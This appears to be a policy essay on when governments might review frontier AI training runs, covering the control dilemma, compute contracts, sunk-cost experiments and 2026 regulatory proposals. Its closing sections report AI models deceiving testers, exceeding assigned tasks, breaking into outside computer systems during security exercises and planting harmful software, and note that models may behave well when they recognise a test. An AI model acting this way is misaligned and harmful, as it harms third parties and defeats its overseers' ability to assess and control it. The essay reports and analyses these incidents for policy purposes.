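David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same dilemma more generally in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Today the problems are well known, but cars are hard to change because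 whole cities depend on them.

Wright thought an agency could find a moment between too early and too late. Collingridge was more pessimistic. He thought useful prediction was impossible early in a technology's life, so he tried instead to make technologies easier to control later. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a society should keep several technologies going, choose many small units over a few huge ones, and favour low fixed costs when it cannot tell what a mistake would cost to fix. The warning signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The breeder reactor had all four, and nuclear power was one of Collingridge's case studies.

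He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand because running short looks like the worst possible mistake. They build for that growth, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to match. The Department of Energy's 1982 statement is a clear example of the first step. In it, the department called the consequences of developing the breeder too early minor compared with the risk of electricity shortages if it came too late.

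The reversibility that Collingridge recommends costs money, and somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that this decision requires the forecasts that Collingridge says nobody can make. A carmaker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution without suspecting that cars would pollute the air. Knowing that mistakes will happen is not enough, because they may be rare or trivial, and then the money spent on flexibility would be wasted. Collingridge replied that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. That works for comparing two designs that cost about the same, but not for deciding whether to pay twice as much for the more flexible one.

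Croy seems to be right about this, but the objection weakens Collingridge's pessimism more than his advice. People are rarely totally ignorant of what a technology might do. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908, because people had lived with cars for the 80 years in between. If predictability is a matter of degree, then how far to go to keep a decision reversible depends on how much anyone can already know about the technology and how bad its effects might be. Both are among the questions Wright told agencies to ask.

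## Which step in an AI project commits the resources

Under NEPA, the same party reviews a project and commits the resources. The federal government, for example, both issued the Palisades oil leases and had to study them. In an AI project, a developer commits the resources and a government would do the reviewing. This makes the retained-power test awkward to apply, because the test depends on when the reviewer loses the power to refuse. If a regulator has the legal power to refuse a training run, no contract between Anthropic and Google would remove it.

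On a strict reading, then, nothing a developer spends or signs is a commitment, as long as the regulator can refuse later and a refusal would still prevent the harm. Supporters of review before training have to show that a later refusal would fail, or else rely on Breyer's looser idea that each step makes a project harder to stop. These arguments point to different steps in the project, partly because "commitment" can mean at least four things:

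1. Money spent, which the developer has paid and cannot get back.
2. Money owed, which the developer must pay under a contract whatever it decides later.
3. Alternatives given up, such as other uses for the chips or other ways to design the model.
4. Weights that exist, which somebody could steal or publish.

### Chips, buildings and cloud contracts

A developer usually commits to paying for compute long before it chooses a training run. Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2, 2026 listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 30,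 and Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total before the end of 2030.

OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Most of Anthropic's spending commitments are firm. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by KSL in September 2026, reported that about 80% of the $518 billion total at the time either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. It can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. By November, the total had risen to $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion, or about a quarter, was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4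 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

The contract with SpaceX is much easier to end. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

The difference resembles the one between the two kinds of oil lease but matters less here. A company leases oil rights to drill in a particular place, whereas a developer can use rented chips to train any model, or none. Anthropic owes Google the money even if it never trains another model, so a regulator that refuses a run doesn't force Anthropic to break the contract.

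A developer can also recover some of what it puts into hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and uses Anthropic's rent to repay the lenders. The lenders hand over the money in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, so they never lend far more than the equipment could cover. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale, and it has promised to cover much of any remaining loss. Investors lent $4.5 billion of the total without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. They evidently thought Anthropic's rent and the second-hand chips were worth something even without that protection.

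Buildings and power connections take longer to arrange. Epoch AI found that five projects to build data centres for Anthropic had borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the first lease lasts ten years. Sites with permits and large power connections are scarce, so if a regulator refused one run today, another tenant would probably want the site. But if the regulator stopped every large run at once, the market for both sites and chips might collapse, because other developers could not train either.

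Lenders, landlords and the authorities that issue building permits can still refuse at this stage, but an AI regulator would have very little to review. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic had already signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Nobody knows what models those chips will train. A regulator could check a data centre's security, as Smith's data-centre licence would, but it would have no proposal to assess for the models, which was the problem that decided *Kleppe*.

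If a government wanted a review to happen before contracts bound developers, developers could make the contracts conditional on permission to train, as NOAA could have done with its promise to the Makah. Contracts for computing already include other conditions. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter AdValorem, lists among them the ability of Anthropic's partners to secure financing or facilities. Cloud companies would presumably charge more to take on the risk that permission is refused.

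### How a developer divides its computing

Final training runs use a small part of this capacity. If they took the same share of OpenAI's research computing in 2025 as Denain and Wu found for 2024 (9.6%), about 5% of the company's total computing went to final runs, 45% to other research and 50% to serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's 2025 cloud bill at $16.3 billion, so the final runs would have cost about $800 million.

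Anthropic devoted a larger share of its computing to research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. Nobody has published the share of that research computing that went to final runs. If it was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, final runs took about 6–14% of Anthropic's total spending on computing.

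These are the best estimates available, but they are rough and probably understate how much a review before training would cover. Denain and Wu count only the runs behind released models, so a very large run whose model was never released is counted as other research. They also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

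Spending has grown a lot since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The example run of 10^26 FLOP, at $104 million to $208 million, would cost as much as one or two days of that spending. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the LessWrong guess for the biggest models of 2026, would cost $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion at the same prices, or about two to three and a half weeks of spending.

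Developers can also move work around. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software to distribute its work across different chips and clouds. If a regulator refused a run, Anthropic could use the chips for experiments, for another model or for its customers. Serving customers depends on demand, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic still has to pay for the compute. In late 2026, though, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

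### Experiments and the start of pretraining

If a regulator refuses a large run, the developer can't recover what it spent on small experiments, but it still knows which designs and data work and can use that knowledge in a smaller or later run. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its research computing in 2024 on things other than final runs. Some of that was surely spent before any given final run, so a review at the start of the run would come too late to affect it. But the experiments would also provide the reviewer's evidence, so a reviewer would have even less evidence before they were done.

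Starting pretraining commits the developer to very little, because it can stop the run whenever it likes. The example cluster costs $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day to rent, but a developer that has already leased the chips for years owes this rent with or without the run. In that case, each day of the run uses up only a day of chip time that could have gone to other work.

The developer gives up some choices about the model more abruptly. Before pretraining, it can leave material such as detailed instructions for making pathogens out of the training data, with little work beyond the filtering. Reliably removing that knowledge after the model has learned it is much harder, and starting again means paying for the run twice. The model's size and basic design are also much harder to change after the run. A reviewer who wants to change how the developer builds the model, and not just whether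 it does, has good reason to speak up before the run.

### From the first weights to internal use

The weights exist from the start of pretraining, but they begin as random numbers that are not worth stealing. They become more valuable as training continues. By the end, the developer has spent all of the run's money, the chips are free for other work, and anyone with a copy of the resulting base model could run it or train it further.

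Under the strict test, the irretrievable step is the theft or publication of the weights, which comes closest to what worried the D.C. Circuit about the Palisades leases. Once a copy is outside the developer's control, a regulator can't remove it by refusing permission for later steps. Finishing the run doesn't have that effect on its own, because while the only copies are on the developer's computers, a regulator with enough authority could order the developer to lock them away or delete them. The existence of the weights does create a risk of theft or publication, which is closer to the harm Breyer described in *Marsh*.

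Post-training is easier to reverse than pretraining. If it goes badly, the developer can discard the result and start again from the base model, losing only the compute used for post-training. That loss grows as post-training grows, and for Cursor's coding model it would have been more than half of the training compute.

Internal use costs little extra, but it is the first stage at which the model does real work on real systems. The developer can withdraw the model afterwards, and so could a regulator that knew it was in use, but neither can undo everything the model has already done. Staff also start to depend on the model, which makes it harder to withdraw.

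### What a review at the start could precede

A review tied to the start of pretraining would come after the developer has signed its long-term contracts and run many of its experiments. It would still come before almost all of the run's own computing, before the developer finalizes the model's data and design, and before there are any weights worth stealing.

So it is misleading to say that such a review comes before the compute is committed, because the developer committed it by contract years earlier, and the run will use only a small part of it. Moving the review back to the signing of the contracts would not help much, because the reviewer would then have only a building and a payment schedule to examine. A government worried about the whole build-out could instead review a developer's programme at regular intervals, as Wright suggested for long research programmes. This different kind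 of review would need to cover the developer's plans for research and security as well as its largest run.

The better argument for reviewing a run before it starts is that no weights exist yet, so a refusal leaves nothing to steal or publish by mistake. This argument would hold even if training were free, but its strength depends on how likely the weights are to leak and how capable the model would be. If the developer plans to publish the model anyway, a review just before publication would still come before the step that can't be undone, unless somebody stole the weights first.

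### Hard cases

A developer that leases a cluster with no run scheduled owes a great deal of money, but it has no weights and still has every choice about a model open. A duty that begins with the run wouldn't apply yet, which seems right, since the developer may use the cluster only to serve customers. Idle chips cost money every day, so the developer has a reason to use them, but not to train any particular model.

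Suppose a regulator finds a run that is 40% complete and never had a review. In the example, the developer is nearly 12 days in and has used $42 million to $83 million of computing. It has saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other information needed to resume training, so a pause wouldn't waste the work done so far, though a permanent refusal would. A late review would still be useful, because it could save the other 60% of the computing and the reviewer could test an actual model. The latest checkpoint is already worth protecting from theft, because it has had more than 20 times the training compute of Qwen3-8B. The model would be rough, since developers usually refine it with smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, but a thief with enough chips could make those adjustments.

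Checkpoints also make it harder to say how big a run is. A developer could plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, and later resume it from the last checkpoint and double its size. If the duty to review depends only on the original plan, it won't apply to this run. A better rule would also require a review before any extension that takes the total over the threshold.

Months of reinforcement learning on an existing model are harder to fit into the scheme. The weights already exist, and the developer may even have published them, so a review at this point can't come before there is anything to steal, but it can still come before the new skills and most of the new spending. However, FLOP are a poor measure of that spending. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15–35% in pretraining. At 10%, the example cluster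 would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, at four times the example run's rent, so a developer could spend as much as the example run cost and use only a quarter of the FLOP.

Reinforcement learning may not have an obvious start either, because a developer can keep adding training to a model it has already released. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method that does not need a clear starting point. Companies would log the chip-hours and type of work for every computing job, and publish how much compute went to making models more capable and how much to everything else. This would cover experiments and post-training as well as final runs. The method would depend on companies labeling their jobs honestly, and Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about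 6%. Even then, the method would measure how much research a company was doing but not whether its next model was dangerous, so it would work better as a complement to reviewing particular runs than as a replacement.

The last case is a small run that copies a larger model. A developer can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax took over 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, as Denain and Wu report. Suppose each exchange averages 2,000 tokens and the copying model uses 10 billion parameters. The formula gives:

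C = 6 × 10^10 × (1.3 × 10^7 × 2,000) ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about one part in 64,000 of the example run, not counting the smaller model's own pretraining. No threshold aimed at frontier runs would cover it, and a threshold low enough to do so would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. Reviewing the copying run would also target the wrong decision, because the larger model's release is what made the copying possible. After release, the larger model's developer can still limit the damage by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk.

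## Sunk costs and the pressure to release a finished model

The argument for early review starts from the premise that money already spent on a run distorts later judgement about the model. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Breyer took a similar view of half-built causeways, but he offered little evidence for it.

A developer might have two reasons to release a model that it would have refused to build. Its managers may go ahead because they have already paid for the training, which is a mistake, since the money is gone whatever they do. Or they may reason, correctly, that because the training is already paid for, the same revenue now justifies a bigger risk. Giving the decision to someone with no stake in the run might prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't change the correct reasoning, because an impartial person would reason the same way.

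### Experiments on people who have already paid

The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw, an organisational psychologist, asked 240 students to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and others learned that a different officer had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave more to the division funded earlier if it had done badly, and they gave the most if they had also picked it themselves. He concluded that people keep investing to justify their earlier decision.

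The experiment has not held up very well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 400 people online. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.4 million on average, against $7.0 million from those who had inherited it. The overall effect of having chosen was 0.41 standard deviations, not far below Staw's 0.49. But people also gave more to a successful division if they had chosen it ($11.5 million against $9.0 million), even though they had nothing to justify. A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division tend to think it is the better one, while the others get theirs at random. Bad results also made people give less, the opposite of what Staw found.

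Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers ran the experiment with 365 Polish speakers (*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, 2021). They also found that people gave more to the division that was doing well, and that it made no difference who had chosen it.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of money already spent, whereas Staw had tested the effect of responsibility. They asked students to imagine running a company with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish. When another 60 students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to start such a project, facing the same rival, only 10 said they would.

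Students who imagined having spent the money also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, averaging 41% compared with 34% for the other students. For AI, this bias may matter more than the willingness to spend, because a developer deciding on release has to estimate the chance of an accident, and the bias could affect that estimate.

An outside reviewer might share some of the bias. When Arkes and Blumer told the story about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students still wanted it to finish the plane, while only 2 of 37 wanted it to start one. In another of their scenarios, economics students whose course had covered sunk costs did no better than anyone else.

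Some students in the plane story may have wanted to finish simply because it looked like a bargain, since spending $1 million would produce a $10 million plane. Students who started from scratch were offered a $1 million plane for $1 million or, in another version, a $10 million plane for $10 million. Arkes and Blumer never offered anyone a $10 million plane for $1 million without the earlier spending.

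The scenario Arkes and Blumer gave the economics students has a worse problem. A student has paid for a $100 ski trip and a $50 one on the same weekend, and expects to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of the first 61 students asked, 33 chose the $100 trip. But in another version, the student had won a choice of the two trips on the radio, and 44 of 86 other students also picked the $100 trip. Sunk costs can't explain their choice, because in that version the student had spent nothing. Perhaps they didn't believe a $50 trip would be better.

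Their theatre experiment was a cleaner test because it used real money. Season-ticket buyers paid the full $15 or got a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.1 tickets each and the discounted buyers used 3.3. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant difference in the second half of the season.

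*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most later experiments have also relied on imaginary scenarios. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) is an exception. Participants earned a lottery by working at a task and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The general tendency to value things more once we own them explained only about a third of the effect.

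The sunk cost bias is probably real, but where people had something at stake, it seems to have affected a minority of them or to have faded. No one in these experiments was asked to judge whether something was safe.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Some people in the nuclear industry hoped to exploit sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. The executive predicted that by the time opponents challenged the licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

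*Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines the Long Island Lighting Company's nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. The company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of about $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion, without ever running it commercially.

Ross and Staw thought the reasons for continuing changed over time. At first the plant looked like a good investment. Later, managers had staked their reputations on it. By the 1980s the whole company depended on it, and writing it off could have meant bankruptcy. Only the middle stage closely resembles Staw's experiment. If stopping would probably bankrupt a company, finishing the project may be its best chance, even if starting it was foolish. A new chairman took over in 1984 and kept trying to open the plant, which suggests that the original decision-makers' pride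 was not the main obstacle.

The executive turned out to be wrong about Shoreham. In 1983 Suffolk County decided it could not safely evacuate people after an accident, and the county and the state refused to take part in emergency planning. The federal regulator licensed the plant for full power in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell it to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates. A late refusal stopped the project, as one eventually did at Clinch River, but customers paid for a plant they couldn't use. Ross and Staw picked Shoreham because it was an extreme case, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies behave this way.

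People have much less time to get attached to a training run than to a nuclear plant like Shoreham. The example run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 29 days and costs about what Anthropic spends on computing in one or two days. Long-term computing contracts are more like Shoreham, because a developer that can't earn enough to pay for them may go bankrupt. A review before each run would not remove the pressure to earn that money.

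### When accepting more risk is rational

Sunk costs can also change a decision for good reasons. Arkes and Blumer describe a lamp factory that Thomas Edison had in the 1880s, which had spare capacity. Running it at full capacity would raise output by 25% and costs by only 2%. His associates thought selling the extra lamps for less than the average cost of making one was a terrible idea. Edison did it anyway and made money, because he had already paid for the factory.

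The same logic applies to risk. Suppose a run costs $200 million, releasing the model earns $600 million, and an accident after release would cost the firm $2 billion. Let p be the chance of an accident. If release is certain to follow, the run is worth starting only when (in millions of dollars):

600 − 200 − 2,000p ≥ 0, so p ≤ 20%

Once the firm has paid for the run, the 200 drops out, and release is worth it when:

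600 − 2,000p ≥ 0, so p ≤ 30%

At a 25% chance of an accident, the firm loses $100 million on average if it trains and releases the model, but gains $100 million on average by releasing a model it already has. Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen, because the $200 million training cost is already spent when the firm decides whether to release. The firm can therefore accept a higher chance of an accident when deciding whether to release than when deciding whether to train. The gap between these two limits is the cost of the run divided by the cost of the accident, so a $400 million run would double it.

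The gap is narrower if the firm has to pay for the chips anyway, because part of the cost is then sunk before there is a run to review. If the best alternative use of the chips is worth $150 million, the firm gives up only that amount by starting the run, and the first limit rises from 20% to 22.5%.

This argument for early review is weaker than it looks. A firm that knows from the start that the chance is 25% won't train the model, so it will never be tempted to release it. The temptation arises only if the risk turns out to be higher than the firm expected. Once the model exists, even a government that cared only about the public should ignore the $200 million, since blocking the release won't recover it.

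A bigger problem is who pays for the accident. Suppose it does $10 billion of damage and the firm bears only $2 billion of that. If $600 million is a fair measure of what the model is worth to everyone, society should accept a risk of at most 6%, but the firm will release the model at anything up to 30%. Making the firm pay for all of the damage would lower its limit by 24 percentage points, while the sunk cost only raised it by 10. (Users usually get more out of a product than they pay for it, so the right limit is probably somewhat above 6%.)

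### The value of being free to withhold

These calculations assume that the firm learns nothing from training. Suppose instead that the chance of an accident is either 5% or 55%, with equal probability, and that training reveals which. Releasing the model is then worth $600 million − $100 million = $500 million if the chance is 5%, and $600 million − $1,100 million = −$500 million if it is 55%.

| | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 55% | Average, after paying for the run |
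|---|---|---|---|
| Firm free to withhold the model | $500 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Firm bound to release it | $500 million | −$500 million | −$200 million |

The option to withhold the finished model is worth $250 million. A regulator reviewing the plan beforehand would see an average risk of 30%, above the 20% limit, and might refuse the run. Refusing would forgo an average gain of $50 million, and nobody would find out which kind of model the run would have produced.

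Refusing in advance is therefore costly if an unreleased model is harmless. But a 5% chance that the dangerous model causes a $2 billion accident while the firm is withholding it would wipe out the whole gain.

The firm also has to withhold the dangerous model. If it released one dangerous model in five, because the tests missed the problem or because managers convinced themselves to disregard the results, the average gain would again be zero.

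A bias would do its harm here, mostly in close cases. In the plane experiment, the students' estimates moved by seven percentage points. If sunk costs made managers underestimate the risk by the same amount, they would put the 55% model at 48% and still withhold it. But they would put a model with a true risk of 33% at 26% and release it.

One remedy is for the developer to write down, before the run, which test results would stop a release. It can do this without predicting what the model will be like, and it has not yet spent the money. The developer could still change its mind later, but that would be harder if a regulator had a copy. In this example, setting these conditions would be a much better use of an early review than refusing the run.

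### What developers have done with finished models

OpenAI faced this kind of decision with GPT-6.1 Astra, and on September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The tests it failed included ones on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI was giving up something of value, since the model had looked like a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

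OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can pay for a model and then not release it, which rules out the strongest claims about sunk costs. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by withholding it. The company had been selling GPT-6 Astra since September 3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A day after the cancellation, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) described a cheaper model from the same series. If GPT-6.1 Astra was an existing model with more training, as its name suggests, much of the earlier work would also have remained usable. And a model that deceives its users is bad for business, so OpenAI might have made the same choice without caring much about the wider public.

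In April 2026, Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview by limiting it to selected partners for defensive security work. If a restricted release of the dangerous model in the worked example would earn $100 million with a 2% chance of an accident, the model would be worth $60 million on average instead of nothing, and the average gain from training would rise from $50 million to $80 million. A regulator who refused the run in advance would also give up this option. It is hard to say what the Mythos case shows about sunk costs, because Anthropic passed up many potential customers, at least for a while, but a firm trying to recover some of its money might also have looked for a restricted use.

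OpenAI has also reportedly rushed its safety testing. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, July 2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4 (Criddle, April 2025). OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

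Shorter testing can easily undo the benefit of waiting for the finished model. The firm in the example gains $25 million on average by training if thorough tests would catch 90% of dangerous models, but loses $25 million on average if hurried tests catch only 70%. OpenAI seems to have hurried its tests of GPT-4o mainly because of launch dates and competitors, and it would have had the same reasons to rush if the model had cost nothing to train. Unlike a review before training, a minimum testing period before release might remove those reasons.

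All of these cases come from two companies, and they became public only because a company announced its decision or somebody talked to a reporter. Outsiders rarely hear about a model that a developer quietly drops, or one that it releases despite private doubts. They also can't tell whether the same managers would have decided differently about a cheaper model. To measure the effect of sunk costs, a researcher would need the spending, test results and release decisions for many models, including abandoned ones, and developers keep most of those records private. If developers had to notify a government before each large run, there would at least be a record of the models they never released.

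## Why review before release may come too late

The argument for early review rests on sunk costs and on a second premise, that a model can do harm before its release. Several models did some harm at that stage in 2026. But months can pass between the start of a run and a release, and a government could step in at any point in between.

### Thirty days before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing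 the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the 90-day review as mandatory, but that is doubtful. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called the signed text nearly identical to a leaked version of the draft. BGR Group found only two notable differences, the shorter review period and a new consulting role for the commerce secretary.

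The law firm WilmerHale concluded in a client note, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, that developers would still control when they release a model. Ten days after the order was signed, the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

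The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the Fable case, and an apparent government request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies, as proof that the order had created a de facto licensing regime. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) used a similar phrase in October, when the administration still had not published its framework. Cooperation is legally voluntary, but a developer that has watched the government shut off a rival's model has good reason to cooperate. The public can't read the conditions for getting this de facto licence, which is unusual for a licensing regime.

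### Bills that would make review compulsory

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would require developers to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

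This is closer to a NEPA review than to a licence. The ban on release applies to developers that don't take part, not to models that do badly in the tests. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The department would also have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licences.

The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect internal use. Its definition of a developer includes a company that has taken steps to start a training run, so the department could probably demand documents at that stage. But the company would not have to wait for an answer before training.

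A separate Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The design duty could matter well before release, depending on its wording, but the senators had not published a text. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election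 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, *Check Before Launch*, makes the general case for compulsory vetting. Developers can leave a voluntary scheme, and the Fable episode suggests that without a statute, decisions will depend on who has called whom. Sexton wants somebody to decide whether each frontier model is safe enough before it is released. Either private auditors licensed by the government or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, could do this. If the center did it, its budget would rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

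The idea of licensed auditors comes partly from the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Among these proposals, this is the clearest power to stop a model before release, though it depends on an auditor having examined the model.

Sexton points out that the United States already vets medicines before they reach the public. But a drug company must also give the Food and Drug Administration a chance to object before it first tests a new drug on people, because the trial itself can hurt someone. The comparison therefore supports a check before dangerous tests as well as one before sale.

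### How harm can come first

A review before release can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Any serious review tests whether the model can break into computers, which requires letting it try, usually with its safeguards turned off. If testers haven't properly sealed off the test system, the model may break into a real one.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that somebody could also steal or leak a model that the developer has withheld. A thief could then remove its safeguards, which researchers have done to some models for as little as $200. The article's example of a leak, Meta's LLaMA, is weak because Meta had already shared the weights with outside researchers. Under S. 2938 that sharing would count as deployment, so a review before release could have taken place before the leak.

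The same article warns that some dangers appear only after release and that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well as a result. Both are good reasons to distrust a clean test result, but they do little to support moving the review to before training, when there is no model to test.

A company's staff can start using a model well before a government sees it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview at least 36 days before the company's selected partners did. If the executive order had already existed, a government that used its full 30 days would still have received the model after Anthropic's staff.

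Developers also use their models internally to help build the next ones. A model with a hidden flaw might write bad training code or weaken the tests for its successor, and a review of the successor might not trace the problem to the earlier model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them for this work. He finds the rule practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, since ordinary customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's training systems. The worry about successors is plausible, but the incidents of 2026 provide much less evidence for it than for the danger in testing.

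### Incidents in 2026

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises the company regularly runs before release. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One of the incidents involved an internal research model. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and other people's computers installed it.

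Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real. It found no evidence that they tried to hide anything or had a goal beyond the exercise. Even so, its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

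Those audits missed behaviour that was easy to find with the right test, but Anthropic had not thought of that test before the incidents. When it later built a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One incident happened in January, and the company did not discover it until August.

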